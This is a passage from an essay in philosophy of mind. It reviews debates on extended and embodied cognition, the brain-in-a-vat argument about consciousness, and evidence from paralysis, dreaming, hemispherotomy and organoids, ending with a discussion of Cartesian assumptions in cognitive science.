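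Rupert has the better case when the subject is memory itself, because laws of learning and forgetting that hold for brains don't hold for a brain and a notebook taken together. Clark and Chalmers's description is more useful for predicting where Otto will go next, as long as his notebook is at hand and legible.

### A body that makes no difference

The functionalist defence creates a problem for embodied cognition, whose distinctive feature, according to Shapiro, is its emphasis on the body. If a notebook can replace part of a brain because only the role matters, a very different body could replace a human one for the same reason. Lakoff and Johnson's spherical being could then think as we do, as long as something in it played the right roles. Wheeler accepts that, for a functionalist, the body matters only because it helps explain how a mind is physically realised.

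Functionalists could avoid this by describing the roles in more detail, down to how the feeling in a hand changes as the fingers close around a cup. Few nonhuman bodies could fill such roles. But at that level of detail Otto's notebook wouldn't fill the role of Inga's memory either, because names written in it don't get forgotten or confused as they do in her memory. So it is hard to use the same functionalism both to count the notebook as part of Otto's mind and to treat the human body as special.

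### Two pendulums and a spring

The dynamicists' route keeps the particular body, since their equations describe actual limbs and forces. Its difficulty, as with the two people talking over each other, is that coupling doesn't tell us where a system ends. Take two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring, and let x and y be their angles from the vertical. For small swings and without friction, the equations might be

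d²x/dt² = −9x − 3.5(x − y)

d²y/dt² = −9y − 3.5(y − x)

The first term in each equation describes gravity and the second describes the spring. If you pull the first pendulum aside and let go, the second gradually starts to swing. After about 3.1 seconds the first is still and the second has all the movement, which then passes back. You can't predict either pendulum's motion without considering the other.

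Now describe the same pendulums by the sum of the angles, p = x + y, and the difference between them, q = x − y. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

d²p/dt² = −9p

d²q/dt² = −16q

Neither equation contains the other's variable, so the equations are no longer coupled, although the spring still connects the pendulums. One can therefore describe the setup as two coupled pendulums, a single system with two moving parts, or two independent patterns of swinging, each involving both pendulums. All three descriptions give the same predictions. Someone replacing a worn pivot will count two pendulums, while someone predicting the rhythm may prefer the patterns.

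The strength of the spring doesn't settle the matter either. If it is reduced from 3.5 to 0.1, the movement takes about a minute and a half to pass from one pendulum to the other instead of 3.1 seconds, but it still passes completely. No spring strength turns the two pendulums into one thing. Dynamicists can answer that brains and bodies are more complicated than pendulums, and that some couplings may be too complex for anyone to separate what each part contributes. They then need a way to recognise such couplings.

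### Changing the part and changing the whole

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, which he calls mutual manipulability, for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. Stopping someone's heart will prevent them from completing a word puzzle, but giving them a word puzzle has little specific effect on the heart. The heart therefore counts as a background condition for solving puzzles, whereas certain areas of the brain pass the test in both directions.

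Otto's notebook also seems to pass the test. If somebody alters the address in it, Otto goes to the wrong street, and if somebody asks him for an address, he opens the notebook. But almost everything else that people use passes too. Changing the light that enters someone's eye changes what they see, and asking them to look at something else changes that light. Beate Krickel calls this the challenge of trivial extendedness.

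Craver also requires that the thing already be a part of the whole, which would block such cases. This is easy to check for a gear inside a watch, but for the notebook it is the point in dispute, because we would have to know whether the whole is Otto or Otto with his notebook. Mutual manipulability is a good way to find out which parts of an agreed system contribute to a task, but we can't use it to decide what the system includes.

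### The broken mouse

Another test looks for signs that a person and a tool are working as a single system. In what its supporters call a component-dominant system, each part has a fixed job and passes on its results, as on an assembly line. In an interaction-dominant system, the parts keep changing one another's behavior, so nobody can separate their contributions to the result. Guy Van Orden and others argued that a pattern of variation called 1/f scaling is a sign of interaction dominance.

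The pattern concerns how small irregularities in someone's behaviour are spread over time. Any irregular series is a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations. In white noise, they all have equal power, and knowing one value doesn't help predict the next. In 1/f noise, also called pink noise, power is inversely proportional to frequency, so fluctuations half as fast have twice the power. Each value is then slightly correlated with values from long before.

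Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, looked for this pattern in people using a computer mouse. They drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's observation that a carpenter hammering smoothly attends to the work and notices the hammer only when something goes wrong. They reasoned that if a working tool is part of the system that does the task, 1/f scaling should appear where hand and tool meet and weaken when the tool fails.

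Six students used a mouse to herd a dot that moved away from their pointer, while counting backwards in threes. Each student did six one-minute trials. About halfway through each trial, the pointer jumped around at random near its proper position for three seconds. The researchers tracked a marker on the hand and calculated its sideways acceleration. They computed a running total of these values, divided it into windows, and measured how far the total typically deviated from a straight line within each window. These deviations grow with window length n in proportion to n^α. Making the windows four times as long doubles the deviations for white noise (α = 0.5) and quadruples them for pink noise (α = 1).

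While the mouse worked, α was clearly above 0.5. When the mouse failed, α fell significantly, to a value only just distinguishable from white noise, and it recovered afterwards. In a second experiment with nine other students, a six-second failure almost stopped the counting, so the students had probably begun attending to the mouse. Dotov and colleagues concluded that the working mouse had been part of a single system with its user.

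The experiment fits Heidegger's description of tools well, but it is weaker evidence about the boundaries of the mind. The researchers calculated α for five-second stretches, so every stretch that included the failure also included at least two seconds of normal use. People also move their hands differently when a pointer jumps about, and that alone could change α, whether or not the mouse had been part of their minds.

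Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Simon Farrell and Roger Ratcliff had already objected in 2004 that 1/f scaling has simpler sources. Several processes that don't interact, and that fade at different rates, can produce something very like it when added together. Suppose that three independent influences on a person's performance, perhaps muscle tension, attention and tiredness, vary by equal amounts, and that their effects fade over about 1, 10 and 100 seconds. Their combined power is about 11 times as great for fluctuations that take a minute as for ones that take 6 seconds, and about 9 times as great for ones that take ten minutes as for ones that take a minute. With perfect 1/f noise, power would increase tenfold at each step, and in a short, noisy recording nobody could tell the difference.

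Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, accepted that component-dominant systems can produce 1/f scaling. They noted another simple source: a limb's mass makes its movements positively correlated over short intervals. They therefore reanalysed the recordings for multifractality, which they considered better evidence of interaction. A series is multifractal if describing it takes a range of scaling exponents rather than one. The range averaged 0.236 before the failure, 0.202 during it, and 0.199 after it.

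The fall was statistically significant, but the range didn't recover when the mouse worked again, which Nie and colleagues had not predicted. If the range shows whether the mouse is part of the system, the mouse was still not part of it at the end of the trial, although people were using the mouse normally again. Nie and colleagues suggest that the mouse's failure had tired people. They rule out general fatigue and practice because the range didn't change from one trial to the next, but this doesn't exclude a decline within each minute.

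Later studies have improved the measurements. *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity* compared movements in the herding task made with a mouse and with a bare hand. It then checked the recordings against artificial series that had the same simple correlations but no interactions between time scales. The recordings differed from the artificial series in both conditions, which answers part of Wagenmakers's objection. The range of exponents was wider with the mouse. But since the difference from the artificial series also appeared with the bare hand, it doesn't by itself show whether the interactions run through the mouse or stay within the body.

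In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021) analysed the movements of 19 blindfolded people who judged whether they could walk through a gap. The participants explored the gap with a wooden rod or a device that vibrated more strongly the closer it was to a surface. Their movements showed stable 1/f-like patterns with both tools. Favela and colleagues combined several measures because they accept that no single measure shows that a person and a tool are one system.

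The exponent also doesn't mean the same thing in every task. Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand, in *Bee-ing In the World*, had ten students follow a virtual bee with their gaze. An exponent calculated from their errors averaged about 0.33 when they could see and hear the bee, 0.53 when they could only hear it, and 0.68 when the sound no longer revealed where it was. This exponent rose as the task got harder, whereas the exponent for the mouse fell when the mouse failed. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the difference. Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues also argue that a user doesn't stop interacting with a mouse when it breaks, since jiggling it to find out what is wrong is also interaction.

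Even a perfect test of whether something is a single system would not show that it is a single mind. Healthy heartbeats are multifractal, and Nie and colleagues cite them as a model for their own analysis, but multifractality does not make the heart a cognitive system. Dynamicists therefore need a mark of the cognitive, a criterion for which processes count as cognitive, as much as Adams and Aizawa do.

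### Facts and choices

Some of this dispute is empirical. It would be less reasonable to count Otto's notebook as part of his mind if he often ignored it, and more reasonable to count a cane as part of its user's mind if the user's brain treated the tip much as it treats a fingertip. But Rupert and Clark can agree on every fact about Otto's brain, notebook and behaviour and still disagree about where his mind ends, because they differ over how much detail belongs in the definition of memory. The right amount depends on what one is trying to explain.

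The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, whom Hutto and colleagues quote, treats the boundary in this way. He says that studying cognition as distributed over people and tools means choosing "a way of looking at the world". The choice isn't arbitrary, because a badly placed boundary cuts through the interactions that need explaining. Someone studying how a blind person crosses a street will miss a good deal by leaving out the cane, but including people's address books won't help explain why they confuse names. Hutto and colleagues reject this flexibility because they think basic minds always involve the world, a claim that depends on their disputed view of content.

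The question is therefore partly empirical and partly a matter of explanatory convenience, and in some cases it may have no single answer. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind*, treat extension as a matter of degree, with interaction-dominant systems at the far end. Clark and Chalmers accept that the answer for intermediate cases may depend on the context of the question. The lack of a single answer is easier to accept for beliefs and memories than for conscious experience, which they allow may depend only on what happens inside the head.

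## Whether a brain without a body could be conscious

Many enactivists think a living body is part of what makes a person conscious, not just something that keeps the brain alive. Ned Block gave the best-known statement of the opposite view.

### Block's claim

In a 2005 review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*, Block accepted that people ordinarily need a body to have experiences. He asked which conditions make up the smallest set sufficient for a given experience, and answered that "nothing outside the brain is part of it". Block thinks that if drifting particles happened to form a lone brain in exactly the state yours is in now, it would have an experience that felt just like yours, although the experience wouldn't be about your surroundings. The brain in a vat is a similar example that doesn't depend on such a coincidence.

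Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, reply that Block's claim confuses what determines a particular experience with what makes a creature conscious at all. A radio's dial determines which station you hear, but only if the radio is on. Neuroscientists study what determines a particular experience when they show a face to one eye and a house to the other and look for cells in the cortex whose activity changes as the person's perception flips between them. To study what makes someone conscious at all, they compare waking people with people under anaesthesia or in a coma. These comparisons show that the brainstem and the thalamus, which lie deep in the brain and help to regulate the body, are crucial.

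Block himself distinguishes the core neural basis of an experience, which makes it this experience rather than another, from the total neural basis, which includes whatever the brain needs to have any experience. Thompson and Cosmelli are right that the face-and-house experiments can't show that the core would be enough without the rest, since everyone in them was already awake. But a brain-bound theorist can respond by including the brainstem and thalamus in what experience requires, since both are in the brain. To show that consciousness requires more than the brain, Thompson and Cosmelli need another argument, which they base on the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment.

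### Building the vat

Cosmelli and Thompson's "Embodiment or Envatment?" follows a suggestion by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks how an engineer would build a brain in a vat. The brain needs a fluid to float in and a supply of blood, or something like it, with the right amounts of oxygen, glucose and salts. The vat also has to adjust the supply to each region from moment to moment, because active neurons need more blood than resting ones.

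A brain in a body regulates much of its own life support. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, give the example of glucose. The brain can make the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, which raise blood glucose, and the cortisol in turn affects the brain. An engineer keeping a brain alive in a vat couldn't set such levels in advance, because they depend on what the brain is doing, and the brain starts most of its activity without outside prompting. The brain and the vat would therefore have to regulate each other.

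The vat must also supply the signals that normally come from the body. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio suggested that a brain with imitation bodily signals might have "some mind" but probably not a normal one. Shapiro objected that if the signals were exactly right, nothing would explain the abnormality. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by pointing out that the same inputs don't guarantee the same brain states, because the brain is very sensitive to small differences. If a difference between two brains doubled every tenth of a second, it would grow about a millionfold in two seconds. Most bodily signals are also responses to something the brain has just done, so a recording of the signals one brain received would soon be wrong for another.

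Finally, the vat has to imitate the world. It must stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with every eye movement the brain tries to make. Dennett argued that no computer could calculate or store in advance the results of everything a brain might decide to do. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs. They argue that equipment that maintains itself, responds to the brain and explores its surroundings is a body, whatever its materials, so the brain would still be embodied.

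The argument about imitating the world is weaker than the argument about blood. Dennett's problem arises when the vat has to simulate a rich world that the brain can explore freely. Simulating the experience of lying still in a dark, quiet room would take far less computing. The blood supply may also require less than a body. In the 1960s the neurosurgeon Robert White removed the brains of monkeys and kept them alive for hours, at first on the blood of another monkey and later with a machine. He recorded electrical activity from them, though nobody knows whether they were conscious. The first method fits Thompson and Cosmelli's argument very well, because the blood came from a living body. The machine fits it less well, because a pump that adds oxygen to blood does much less than a body does.

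### From needing a body to having it as a part

Suppose the engineers do need to build a substitute body. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that if the brain processes crucial for consciousness can't occur without a body, we have reason to think the body is part of the basis of consciousness and not only a cause of it.

Mutual dependence doesn't make one thing part of another. The heart and lungs constantly depend on each other, yet the lungs aren't part of the heartbeat. Cosmelli and Thompson could reply that the brain and body are much more closely entangled than the heart and lungs. They also argue that nobody has a clear way to separate causes from parts in the biology of consciousness. If they are right, this is as much a problem for the claim that the body is part of the basis of consciousness as for the claim that it is a cause.

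Thompson and Cosmelli give a more careful version of this argument, which they take from Susan Hurley. In the vat thought experiment, we are supposed to keep the brain the same while changing everything around it. We can do that only if we can disconnect the brain from one set of surroundings and connect it to another without altering its activity. If the brain's activity changes whenever the body's does, the test is impossible, and the thought experiment doesn't support Block's view.

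That seems right as far as it goes, but Thompson and Cosmelli also accept Hurley's point that experiences might always be the same when brain states are the same, even if nobody can separate brain from body in an explanation. This is most of what Block wanted. Their remaining claim is that scientists who look only at neurons will not be able to explain why a creature is conscious, which may well be true. The brain's supporting cells and the immune system affect mood and pain, for example, and nobody yet knows which of these a full account would have to include.

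Thompson and Cosmelli also reject Block's claim about what a lone brain would experience. They doubt that it would hold together long enough to experience anything, and they compare it to a stomach that goes through its usual motions outside a body without digesting. The comparison works for seeing, if seeing is a relation to something in front of you. Someone who hallucinates a dagger isn't seeing one, however vivid it is. But the hallucination is still an experience, and Block's claim was about what the lone brain would experience, not about whether it would be perceiving the world.

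### Too slow to be part of experience

Clark agrees with Block that consciousness is probably in the head, but he doesn't base this on the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. He imagines a brain with damage to the area that handles visual motion, in a vat that supplies the missing activity. The brain would experience motion, but this wouldn't show that the motion area plays no part in ordinary experiences of motion. Similarly, if a vat kept a brain conscious by doing everything that a body and world normally do, this wouldn't show that the body and world only cause ordinary experiences and don't help constitute them.

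Clark then looks for the strongest enactive argument. Noë had claimed that a momentary duplicate of your brain would experience nothing, because experience takes time, like a dance. Clark replies that the duplicate could, by chance, last for several seconds and go through the same changes as your brain. An enactivist's best answer is that some experiences may depend on a sequence of brain states that can't occur in nature unless the body and the world take part. Noë's example is the flavour of a wine, which perhaps only a liquid rolling over a tongue can produce. Similarly, an orchestra might be able to play in a certain way only under a certain conductor. If the brain and body also affect each other so densely that nobody can separate their contributions, counting only the brain as the basis of experience starts to look arbitrary.

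Clark finds this the only promising argument for extending consciousness, but he doesn't think it is enough. One thing can affect another without being part of it, as a bowling alley affects a spinning ball, but a brain-bound theorist can't simply assume that the body is like the alley. This leaves the dispute unresolved, so Clark turns to timing.

Limbs and muscles have mass, so they can't follow very fast signals. Engineers call something that lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones a low-pass filter. The wall of a room is one, which is why you hear mostly the bass from next door. A simple filter of this kind reduces a signal of frequency f to the fraction

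1/√(1 + (f/f₀)²)

of its original strength, where f₀ depends on the filter. If f₀ is 5 cycles a second, a signal at 1 cycle a second keeps 98 per cent of its strength and one at 40 cycles keeps 12 per cent. Some neuroscientists think that conscious experience requires groups of neurons to fire together with a precision of about a thousandth of a second. If they are right, Clark argues, loops that run out through the muscles and back are too slow to belong to the process. They can only drive it.

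Thompson and Cosmelli object that light passes through the eye much faster than the brain can respond to it, so the body doesn't slow everything down. Hearing is an even better example, because people can detect differences of about ten millionths of a second between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. This is a good reply about incoming signals, but it doesn't help with loops that include a movement, which enactivists care about most.

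They also object that Clark explains only particular experiences, which come and go quickly, and ignores the background state of being awake, which changes slowly. Hanna (2011), in *Minding the Body*, goes further and suggests that even if reflective experience needs fast processes in the brain, there may be an unreflective kind of consciousness that occurs more slowly throughout the living body, as far as the skin. Hanna points out that a thyroid disorder or a surge of adrenaline can change what it is like to be someone. That is true, but a hormone could do this by changing the brain. The background state is a more serious problem for Clark, because nothing in his argument shows that being awake depends only on fast processes.

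The argument about fast experiences also has a gap. A slow thing can be part of a process that has fast parts, and Clark thinks that hand gestures can be part of reasoning. His argument works only if experience consists entirely of the fast processes, and he acknowledges that this depends on theories that may turn out to be false. He adds that the conclusion holds only for humans as they are now, because a fast enough link between a brain and a machine might extend consciousness.

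### Paralysis

If consciousness depended on movement, paralysis should reduce it. Many psychologists of the early twentieth century expected something like this. According to *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, Margaret Washburn collected many experiments in support of the theory that all thought originates in movements, including some too small to see.

In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith volunteered to test what complete paralysis does to the mind. His colleagues injected him with about two and a half times the dose of purified curare needed to stop his breathing. Curare stops nerves from activating the muscles. A ventilator kept him alive. When he recovered, he said he had been fully conscious throughout and could report what people had said and done around him.

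*Inner speech and the body error theory* argues that the experiment proves less than people suppose. Smith's colleagues recorded electrical activity in his brain and heart but not in his speech muscles. Other researchers had found muscle activity of up to 20 microvolts in animals given curare, so Smith's muscles might have stayed slightly active. The experiment also tested only whether he was conscious, not whether he could talk to himself silently. Still, if thinking consisted of muscular activity, we would expect losing nearly all of it to make some difference, and Smith noticed none. We can learn little from the result about the rest of the body, because his heart and gut kept working and he could still feel what people did to him.

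Smith's paralysis was brief, but locked-in syndrome can last for decades. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, and it leaves people awake and able to think but unable to move anything except their eyes and eyelids. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno, Steven Laureys and colleagues published a survey of 65 people with the syndrome, who answered with the help of a carer. The respondents were plainly conscious; 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy.

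In 2013, Miriam Kyselo and Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that locked-in syndrome is a real difficulty for theories that explain cognition by sensorimotor skills. Defenders of these theories can reply that locked-in people learned the skills before their strokes, but then the body matters only as part of their history. Kyselo and Di Paolo instead identify the body with a self-maintaining system that has something at stake in what happens to it. On this view, a locked-in person is paralysed but still fully embodied, and still makes sense of the world, often with other people's help.

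This is consistent with autopoietic enactivism, which has never identified the body with its muscles. But it weakens Thompson and Cosmelli's argument that the vat would need sensorimotor equipment, because someone who can move only their eyes has very little of it. This view of the body also makes the theory very hard to test, because every living patient has a self-maintaining body and so none could count against it.

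Some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) eventually lose control even of their eyes. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* describes a theory that ideas come from the consequences of voluntary action, so a person whose efforts never have any effect should gradually stop having ideas. For years this seemed to fit the evidence, because no completely paralysed patient had learned to communicate through a brain-computer interface. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported that one man had. With electrodes in his motor cortex, he learned to change the pitch of a tone by changing the activity of the cells, and he used this to choose letters at about one a minute. His requests included soup and beer. His case shows that goal-directed thought can survive without any voluntary movement, though it doesn't rule out that some other patients'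 thinking fades.

### Speaking in the head

Recordings from paralysed people can also show what the brain does when people talk silently to themselves. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. One of the four was on a ventilator and communicated using only the eye muscles, while the others could still make some sounds.

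The researchers first used seven short words, so random guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. For one participant, the program identified 72.6 per cent of the words the person only imagined saying, compared with 97.9 per cent of those they tried to say aloud. It also did better than chance with imagined words from the participant who couldn't speak at all. In the three who could make sounds, the researchers decoded whole imagined sentences as they happened. The program got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 per cent wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000, which two people tried.

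The activity for an imagined word looked like a weaker version of the activity for the same word spoken aloud, and a separate signal distinguished trying to speak from imagining it. Some of this activity appeared without instructions to imagine words. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the numbers the program decoded tended to rise as they counted.

Other evidence connects inner speech with movement. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people and found more activity in the speech motor areas when people made their inner speech louder. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* reports that brain activity just before silent speech resembles the preparation for a movement, and concludes that inner speech may be "a kind of action". This fits an embodied view, since the brain seems to use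 its machinery for speaking when we think in words. But if inner speech is an action, people can perform it without using their mouths. All four of Kunz's participants had learned to talk in the ordinary way, so we can't tell from that study's results whether someone who had never controlled a mouth could have inner speech of this kind.

### Dreaming

Almost everyone goes through something like Smith's experiment each night. In REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the brainstem blocks signals to most muscles except those for breathing and eye movement. People can dream of running down a street while lying still in a dark room. People woken during this stage report a dream about four times in five.

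Clark doesn't think dreams settle the matter, because waking perception might depend on the active body even if dreams don't, just as some experiences involve the brain's auditory areas and others don't. Noë adds that dreams are less stable than waking life. A line of print may read differently when the dreamer looks back at it, as we would expect if the world normally keeps experience stable. That is a reasonable point about detail and stability, but making it means accepting that vivid experience can occur with hardly any help from the surroundings.

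A dreamer has a sleeping body and may also draw on memories of past movement. In 2011 Isabelle Arnulf's group collected dream reports over six weeks from 15 people with paralysed legs, five of whom had been paralysed since birth. All five reported moving their legs in dreams. People can therefore dream of moving their legs without ever having moved them. But these five had used the rest of their bodies and had watched other people walk all their lives.

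### Cortex cut off from the world

Dreaming brains still exchange signals with the body. In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", streams of experience in brain tissue that receives no signals from the senses and can't affect behaviour. Their best human candidate comes from hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect a large part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the nervous system but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient goes on talking and acting with the other hemisphere, but can't report any experience that occurs in the isolated one.

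Bayne, Seth and Massimini later took part in a study of electrical activity in the isolated cortex. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared recordings from ten awake children before the operation and between about six months and three years after it. The operation had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three.

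After the operation, large slow waves, fewer than two a second, appeared over the isolated cortex. Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply the power of the activity falls as its frequency rises. If power is proportional to f^β, where f is frequency, activity at 10 cycles a second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle a second when β = −2, and a thousandth when β = −3. Steeper slopes are typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia. The slope over the isolated cortex became steeper in all ten children, reaching values that 44 healthy children showed only in the deeper stages of non-REM sleep. The slope over the connected hemisphere stayed close to the waking range.

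Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that the isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none. People sometimes have experiences during deep sleep. In three sets of studies they cite, people woken from non-REM sleep reported a dream 12 to 45 per cent of the time and no experience 22 to 50 per cent of the time. Children with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp can also miss a small area that is more awake than its neighbours.

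The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of two children whose isolated hemispheres showed patterns like those of minimally conscious patients. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 people who had the operation, eight of whom had isolated hemispheres intact enough to analyse. It examines the default-mode network, a group of areas that become more active when people daydream or remember. In the isolated hemispheres, activity in these areas still rose and fell together, much as it did in 24 healthy people, but it had largely lost its normal tendency to fall when activity in other areas rose. Bauer and colleagues regard the network's activity as necessary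 but not sufficient for consciousness. Even its necessity is doubtful, because people can have intense experiences while psychedelic drugs disrupt the network.

If the isolated cortex is unconscious, that doesn't favour the enactive view over the brain-bound one, because the cortex has lost its connections with the thalamus and brainstem as well as with the senses and muscles. The connected hemisphere stayed awake despite also losing its links with the other hemisphere, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from deep in the brain, an explanation Block can accept. It would be much more informative if an isolated hemisphere turned out to be conscious, because that would show that experience can continue without any current loop through the senses and muscles. The tissue would still be supplied with blood by a body, though, and would have developed in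 one.

Only brain tissue grown in a laboratory has never had a body. Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, describes organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown from stem cells, whose electrical activity after ten months resembles that of some premature babies. A conscious organoid would be a serious problem for any view on which consciousness requires a body, but a resemblance between recordings is weak evidence of experience. A better test, which Colombo and Bauer both recommend for isolated hemispheres, is to stimulate the tissue and measure the complexity of its response. Researchers calibrated that test on people who could say whether they had been conscious, all of whom had bodies. It might reasonably apply to a hemisphere that used to belong to such a person, but applying it to an organoid requires assuming that the body makes no difference.

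## Whether these approaches escape the Cartesian picture

Enactivists often treat the idea of a conscious brain without a body as a leftover from Descartes. Critics make much the same charge against enactivism and most of the other approaches that claim to have abandoned Cartesianism. Whether the charge is fair depends on which of the four Cartesian theses it concerns.

### Who rejects what

All the approaches reject the immaterial mind because they explain thinking in terms of brains, living bodies and physical surroundings. They differ over the other three theses.

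| Approach | Immaterial | Self-sufficient | Self-contained | Representational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded concepts | Rejects | Rejects in part: a brain needs a history of seeing and handling things | Keeps: the brain re-enacts that history on its own | Keeps: a simulation stands for an absent thing |
| Dynamical models | Rejects | Leaves open: the same mathematics could describe a mind that grew up alone | Rejects for many tasks: brain, body and surroundings keep affecting one another | Divided: some models include representations |
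| Extended mind | Rejects | Leaves open: the argument is about how a mind works now | Rejects: a notebook can be part of a mind | Keeps: the notebook's entries have content |
| Autopoietic enactivism | Rejects | Rejects: people develop their abilities partly through one another | Rejects: sense-making relates an organism to its surroundings | Rejects for basic cognition: sugar can matter to a bacterium that has no description of it |
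| Sensorimotor enactivism | Rejects | Rejects in part: perceivers learn by moving | Disputed: the perceiver's knowledge might be in the brain | Disputed: that knowledge might be a representation |
| Ecological psychology | Rejects | Rejects in part: animals learn which patterns to rely on | Rejects: a moving animal uses information in the light | Rejects: the patterns guide action directly |
| Radical enactivism | Rejects | Rejects: thoughts with content depend on a community | Rejects: basic minds consist in dealings with the world | Rejects for basic cognition, keeps for thought that uses language |

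Zahidi argues in *How to Leave Descartes Behind* that only enactivism breaks radically with the Cartesian picture. Embodied and embedded theorists often say that people "off-load" mental work onto their surroundings, as someone does by counting on their fingers. Zahidi thinks this implies that an isolated mind could do the same work, only more slowly and less reliably. He similarly objects that the parity principle takes for granted that processes in the head are cognitive in their own right. Enactivists instead start from interaction and hold that no thinking subject exists before it.

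The complaint about off-loading reads too much into the word. Few people could multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so saying that we off-load the calculation onto paper doesn't imply that an isolated mind could do it. The complaint about parity overlooks the functionalist's reason for accepting parity. For a functionalist, a brain process is cognitive because of its causal role, and a notebook has to meet the same standard. Brains are just where we found the first examples. Zahidi is right, though, that Clark and Chalmers don't challenge the idea that cognition involves representation.

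Mark Rowlands reaches nearly the opposite verdict. *Review of Mark Rowland's The New Science of the Mind* (Madary, 2011) explains that Rowlands builds his non-Cartesian view by combining the embodied and extended minds into "the amalgamated mind". He drops the embedded mind because it only says that thinking depends causally on the surroundings. He also drops the enacted mind, mainly in Noë's version, as either implausible or no stronger than the embedded one. Rowlands wants to know where mental processes take place, and he has a clear answer when a notebook is part of a memory. Zahidi cares more about how a mind comes to exist at all. They also judge different forms of enactivism, since Zahidi relies on the autopoietic and radical versions.

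Wheeler thinks a real revolution in cognitive science would have to stop confining the mind to the head and stop using representations to explain basic thought. Functionalists about the extended mind can extend the mind beyond the head, but they have no interest in giving up representations. Radical enactivists may be able to explain basic thought without representations, but in his view they haven't established that the mind extends beyond the head.

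### Eight principles and a sandwich

Wheeler had earlier drawn up a much more detailed account of what is Cartesian about cognitive science. In Wheeler (2005), *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, he traces a set of principles back to Descartes and argues that they survive in both symbolic models and neural networks. Masís (2014), in *Naturalizing Dasein*, quotes all eight, which come to roughly this:

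- A thinker normally faces the world as a subject confronting separate objects.
- Representations, and the ways the mind transforms them, explain intelligence.
- Most intelligent action comes from all-purpose reasoning, which picks out the relevant representations and works out what to do.
- Perceiving is a kind of inference.
- Action guided by perception runs in cycles of sensing, representing, planning and moving.
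- The environment sets problems, supplies information and serves as a stage for carrying out plans.
- Once the senses have delivered their information, scientists can explain the thinking without considering the body.
- Psychological explanations rarely need to say much about timing.

The robot Shakey fits nearly all of these. Wheeler claims only that, for each principle, either most cognitive scientists assume it or some of the field's most admired work displays it. The list is more useful than a general accusation of Cartesianism because the rivals reject different items. Barsalou keeps representations but denies that one can explain concepts while ignoring the body, Gibson denies that perceiving is inference, and dynamicists object above all to the neglect of timing.

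Wheeler himself keeps some representations in his account of cognition. Welchman (2008), in a review also called *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, describes Wheeler's main example, a robot with circuits modelled on a housefly's. The robot heads for a light while avoiding obstacles, using a "snap map", a brief record of relative motion that is centred on its own sensors and tied closely to its steering. This map is very different from a general-purpose description of the room. Wheeler thinks a great deal of intelligence depends on such action-oriented representations.

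Welchman also states the charge against symbolic artificial intelligence, which is that it replaced Descartes' two substances with two kinds of explanation, physics for the body and logic for thinking. But two kinds of explanation needn't be a problem. An accountant can explain a spreadsheet's total by its formulas and an engineer can explain it by the computer's voltages, and neither explanation requires the computer to have an immaterial mind. Welchman further doubts Wheeler's alternative because linguists have had considerable success explaining fluent speech by unconscious rules and representations. People speak fluently without thinking about grammar, so speech looks like the sort of smooth skill that Wheeler wants to explain without rules.

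Wheeler suggests that sensory and motor transducers are today's version of the pineal gland, the small organ in the brain where Descartes thought that mind and body met. Nobody now believes they meet there, but cognitive scientists still need something to convert physical stimuli into representations and representations back into movement. However, a microphone turns sound into voltage without any mystery, because both are physical. The remaining difficulty is the problem of content, or how a voltage or a nerve signal could be about anything.

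The philosopher Susan Hurley attacked the view of the mind that she calls the "classical sandwich" in *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, with perception as input, action as output and cognition as the filling. Times Higher Education's *Self emerges from the myths* (1999), a review of her book *Consciousness in Action*, gives the example of someone who sees a cricket ball coming, ducks, hears a window break and boxes the ears of the boy with the bat. On the sandwich view, the sights and sounds go into the mind, and the ducking and the blow come out. Hurley instead proposes layers that each run all the way from sensing to acting, much as in Brooks's robots.

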